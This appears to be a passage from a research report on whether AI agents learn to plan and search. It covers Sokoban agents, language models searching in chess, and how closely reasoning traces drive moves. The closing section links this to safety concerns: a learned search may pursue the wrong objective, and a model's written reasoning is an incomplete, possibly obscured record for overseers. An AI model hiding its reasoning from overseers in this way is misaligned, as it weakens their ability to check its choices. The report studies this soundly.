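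A separate search is much easier to read than a network's memory. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a network to predict an agent's next five actions, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. Giving the network the main line of MuZero's search raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, while giving it DRC's memory helped only moderately. However, that DRC agent had trained for just 25 million steps, and in the FAR.AI agent most of the benefit from extra thinking time developed over the first 70 million, so a fully trained DRC might have been more predictable.

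### From Sokoban to chess

DRC shows that reinforcement learning can produce long plans, and at least a limited search for routes, in a network trained without examples of search. That removes a doubt about the 2019 argument that Leela's networks left open, because their look-ahead could have come entirely from their training targets. It does not show that strong play requires such a search. The ResNet solved 96% of levels without memory between moves, although Bush and colleagues and the FAR.AI group report signs of planning in networks of that type as well.

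The method would not transfer to chess, because it depends on extending paths from both ends and joining them, and an opponent's replies make sequences of moves much harder to join. Chess also has no marked square from which to work backward, because checkmate can occur in a vast number of positions.

Storing plans would also be harder in chess. One arrow per square is nearly enough to record a Sokoban plan, and the separate short-term and long-term channels handle cases where two boxes cross the same square at different times. A chess network that compared several lines would have to store a different arrangement of pieces for each.

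The closest these studies come to an opponent is the ghosts that chase the player in a small version of Pac-Man. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a DRC agent playing this game, but the ghosts follow fixed rules with some randomness and do not search for moves that would defeat the agent's plan.

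## Language models that write out their search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs its whole network again for each token. Each pass can use the text written so far, so a search that would not fit into the layers of a single pass can continue over thousands of passes, with the text as its memory.

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of combining a language model with search. In external search, a program runs MCTS and calls the model for predictions. In internal search, the model writes out a search tree itself. This report calls the second method "written search" because the search takes place in the model's output, not in its activations.

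### External search and written search

The model has 2.7 billion parameters and the same design as Google's Gemini models, but it trained only on games in text form. It plays chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a version of chess with 960 possible starting positions. Given a position, it writes a list of legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It learned these estimates from game engines, including Stockfish for chess.

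The model also learned to write the position that follows a move. The external search can therefore use the model to get the legal moves, the evaluations, the next position and whether the game has ended, and it needs a separate program for the rules only in Hex. The model wrote the next position correctly for practically all of the puzzle positions tested, and for 99.6% of random boards that would never arise in normal play.

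The table shows how many Elo points the external search added to the model's rating without search.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 99 | 244 | 171 |
| 250 | 175 | 154 | 330 | 289 |
| 500 | 225 | 228 | 347 | 335 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 283 | 401 | – |
| 2,000 | 340 | 324 | – | – |

The figures for Connect Four and Hex are probably somewhat too high, because the version without search used only the most likely value of each move, while the search used the average of the model's whole distribution. In chess, that difference alone is worth 50 points.

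Running ten times as many simulations added about 200 rating points in chess, compared with 800 for KataGo in Go, though frequent draws narrow rating gaps in chess. On a scale tied to published engine ratings, 2,000 simulations raised the model from 2,923 to 3,209. Those engine ratings come from blitz games, and the model with search would be too slow to play blitz. In the tournament, Stockfish's strongest setting, with two seconds per move, was still 283 points ahead of the model with search.

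To teach the model to write out its search, Schultz and colleagues trained it further on search trees written as text, with evaluations from Stockfish. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each turn and how far to look ahead. The model scores the moves in the current position, writes the positions that follow the best ones, scores the moves there, and passes the values back by the minimax rule. In one example, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After looking one step further along its top three lines, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

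The largest trees tested had four candidate moves at each turn and were two moves deep, for a total of only 20 future positions. The model wrote a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and its rating rose with the size of the tree. The weights were the same at every size, so the improvement came from the longer search rather than extra training. But the researchers had taught the model this procedure by example, so the result does not show that a model would learn to search by itself.

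### Chess with and without written reasoning

Reasoning models, which are language models that write a long chain of thought before they answer, provide a better test. Their developers train them largely by rewarding good final answers. These models play chess much better than models that answer directly.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. The models without reasoning failed in 71.9% of their games because they did not follow the instructions for making a move, and they rarely lost by checkmate.

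Comparing one model at different reasoning settings gives better evidence about the quality of its moves. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered, meaning it made a move that reduced its chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, on 11.2% of its turns at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. It played Stockfish's top move on 10.8% of its turns at low effort and 19.5% at medium effort. Of the models that played against a chess engine in these experiments, the best was o3 at low effort, with an estimated rating of only 758.

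Models have since become much stronger. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* covers models released up to November 2026. The models play each other and several engines with known Lichess ratings, and forfeit a game after trying two illegal moves in a row. The table includes every model with at least 15 games both with and without reasoning, using its highest reasoning setting.

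| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 487 | 1,430 | 943 |
| GPT-5 | 220 | 1,085 | 865 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 | 1,010 | 835 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | −500 | 235 | 735 |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 | 1,072 | 427 |
| GPT-5.5 | 103 | 501 | 398 |
| GLM-4.6 | −296 | −226 | 70 |

The ratings are uncertain by up to about 400 points either way. When they play without reasoning, five of these models rank below a random player, whose rating chessbenchllm sets at 400. The random player never forfeits, because it chooses only legal moves. Without reasoning, GPT-5's first attempt was illegal 8.8% of the time. If its second attempts failed equally often, it would forfeit about a quarter of 40-move games. Much of the benefit of reasoning for the weaker models may therefore come from keeping track of the board, which a chess program does with a few lines of code.

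More reasoning does not always raise a model's rating. GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at its low reasoning setting and 501 at its highest. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1,643 without any written reasoning, higher than any model in the table.

Recent reasoning models top the chessbenchllm list. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 2,243 after 13 games, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 1,996 after 61. *ChessArena* (2026) reported that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players, but 20 entries on the list now rank above it. Eubos, an engine that uses search and is rated 2,357, has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other.

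A second benchmark shows how hard chess was for language models until recently. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five human players rated between 1,700 and 2,400 tried 20 puzzles each, and the two best solved 75%.

### What the reasoning contains

Google DeepMind's own account of how its Gemini models play chess describes reasoning more like a human's than a chess engine's. According to Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, the models use pattern recognition to narrow down the moves worth considering, and they reason about concepts such as pawn structure and king safety. This account does not show how far ahead the models look or whether looking ahead affects their choice of move.

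In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models playing four-in-a-row, in which players place pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board and try to line up four. They avoided chess because models might play it from memory, having seen so much of it in training. They collected 9,696 complete chains of thought from 14 models and had GPT-5 turn the moves mentioned in each one into a tree.

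The trees contain candidate moves, the opponent's replies and further moves, and a model often goes back to the current position to examine another candidate. The trees are shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1 to 3.5 moves depending on the model, compared with an earlier estimate of 4 to 6 for humans. Models that wrote larger trees won more often because they considered more candidates. Depth made no measurable difference once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates.

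They then used two formulas to try to predict each model's move from its tree. One scored only the position directly after each candidate move. The other scored the positions at the ends of the lines and passed the values back by minimax. The first formula predicted every model's moves better. When the two disagreed and one was right, the first was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. Scoring only the first position can still take account of the opponent's threats, and the models that gave these threats more weight won more games.

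Predicting a model's choice does not show that the text caused it, so Chen and colleagues also deleted parts of the reasoning and had three models choose again.

| Text deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Final decision and all discussion of the most-discussed alternative | 0.0–1.2% |
| Final decision and discussion of the chosen move, except its immediate consequences | 2.5–4.5% |
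| The same, but with deeper look-ahead also kept | 2.1–3.7% |

The model's written analysis of its chosen move therefore mattered, but almost all of the effect came from the first step. These models write out a tree and then use it much as a searchless chess network uses its evaluator. Chen and colleagues studied only one game and could not include models whose developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Deeper search may help more in chess.

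Written plans can also be wrong about the board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play on a three-by-three board. In one position, the model planned a move and a forced reply that would lead to a win. The paper notes that the move was optimal although the model had miscounted the pieces. The plan was also impossible, because the square for the opponent's reply was already occupied. If the players had alternated turns, the opponent was threatening to win on both remaining squares, so either move would have lost and either counts as optimal. In a second example, the model again chose an optimal move after writing that the board had one empty square when it had six.

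### Why MCTS fits text poorly

If models make little use of the trees they write, a program could instead run MCTS over their reasoning, as AlphaZero does over chess moves. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo as a personal project, discussed the difficulties of doing this in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Eric Jang*.

The first is the number of possible next steps. MCTS learns which moves are good by returning to them, but Jang points out that a language model would almost never produce the same step twice. Nearly every visit count would then be 0 or 1, so the counts would not show which step was best. A 20-word sentence with ten plausible options for each word would have 10²⁰ versions, whereas a chess position has about 35 legal moves. Many of those versions would mean the same thing, so the search would split its evidence about one idea among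 many branches. KataGo can merge branches that reach the same position, but there is no comparably simple test of whether two sentences make the same point.

A program could instead have the model generate a few alternative steps and search only among those. This makes the tree manageable, but the search cannot find a step the model didn't generate.

The second difficulty is evaluation. An evaluator for Go can learn from the definite results of games, but it is much harder to judge how promising a half-finished argument is. Schultz and colleagues used engines to score their training positions, and they call the design of good evaluators for general conversation an open question. Jang adds that PUCT might favour obvious thoughts that are correct but do not help solve the problem.

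Text also has no fixed rules that determine what follows from a step. A program can determine exactly what a text will look like with one more sentence, but not whether that sentence follows from the previous ones or how another person would respond. Jang therefore considers mathematics, with its stricter logical structure, a more natural fit for tree search than a business negotiation.

Without a search, training has less to learn from. AlphaGo Zero's search supplied a better target for every move, whereas current training of language models usually rewards or penalizes a whole answer as one action. Jang gives the example of two equally strong Go players who play 100 games of 300 moves, where one player wins 51 games because of a single improved move. A method that reinforces every move by each game's winner has one useful example among roughly 30,000 moves. This can work with enough games,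 but it is inefficient.

Jang does not rule out a return of tree search for language models. Google researchers tried it for reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and Jang thinks it is still an open question whether the approach can work.

Other kinds of search over text have succeeded where a program can test the results. Li and colleagues used such a search to find the game-playing algorithms they added to their PPO networks. Their system picks an existing program, has a language model propose changes to the code, compiles the new version and measures how well it plays. Each candidate is a complete program, so the system never evaluates a half-written one. In tests across more than 400 environments, the resulting algorithms ranked above most of the 15 established versions of MCTS used for comparison.

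A model can also work out missing rules itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based environments in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra wrote down each environment's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. This is strong evidence that it planned with a learned model of the rules, but not necessarily that it compared several plans.

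### Written search and the 2019 argument

Reasoning models partly support Hubinger and colleagues' argument. Nobody gave these models a search program, and their training rewards good answers, yet they write out candidate moves and replies. This text affects which move they choose, so the process meets a modest definition of search.

It is less clear that reward produced this behaviour. Before reinforcement learning, language models train on a huge amount of human writing, including analyses of games, so reward may have strengthened a habit they had already learned by imitation. The Sokoban agent DRC is better evidence that reward can produce planning, because it had no examples of planning to copy.

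The chess results also do not show that a strong policy has to search. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct outranks many reasoning models without writing any analysis, and Schultz and colleagues' model was already strong before they added search. Both models could still look ahead within a single forward pass, as Leela's networks do.

The safety concern behind the 2019 argument was that a learned search might pursue the wrong objective. Written search helps with this because its candidates, and the reasons for choosing among them, are at least partly in readable text. But the text is an incomplete record. When Chen and colleagues deleted everything a model had written about its chosen move, it still chose the same move in 40% to 68% of cases, so the remaining text or computation inside the network was enough to produce that choice. A private shorthand like GPT-6 Astra's could make the record harder to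 read.

One response is to train models to write better reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a chess model trained on examples containing candidate moves and continuations based on Stockfish's analysis. The researchers check how many of Stockfish's best moves appear among the model's candidates, and how closely the model's predicted continuation matches Stockfish's. These checks can show that the written analysis is good chess, but not that the model's move depends on it. Testing that requires changing the text and seeing whether the move changes.
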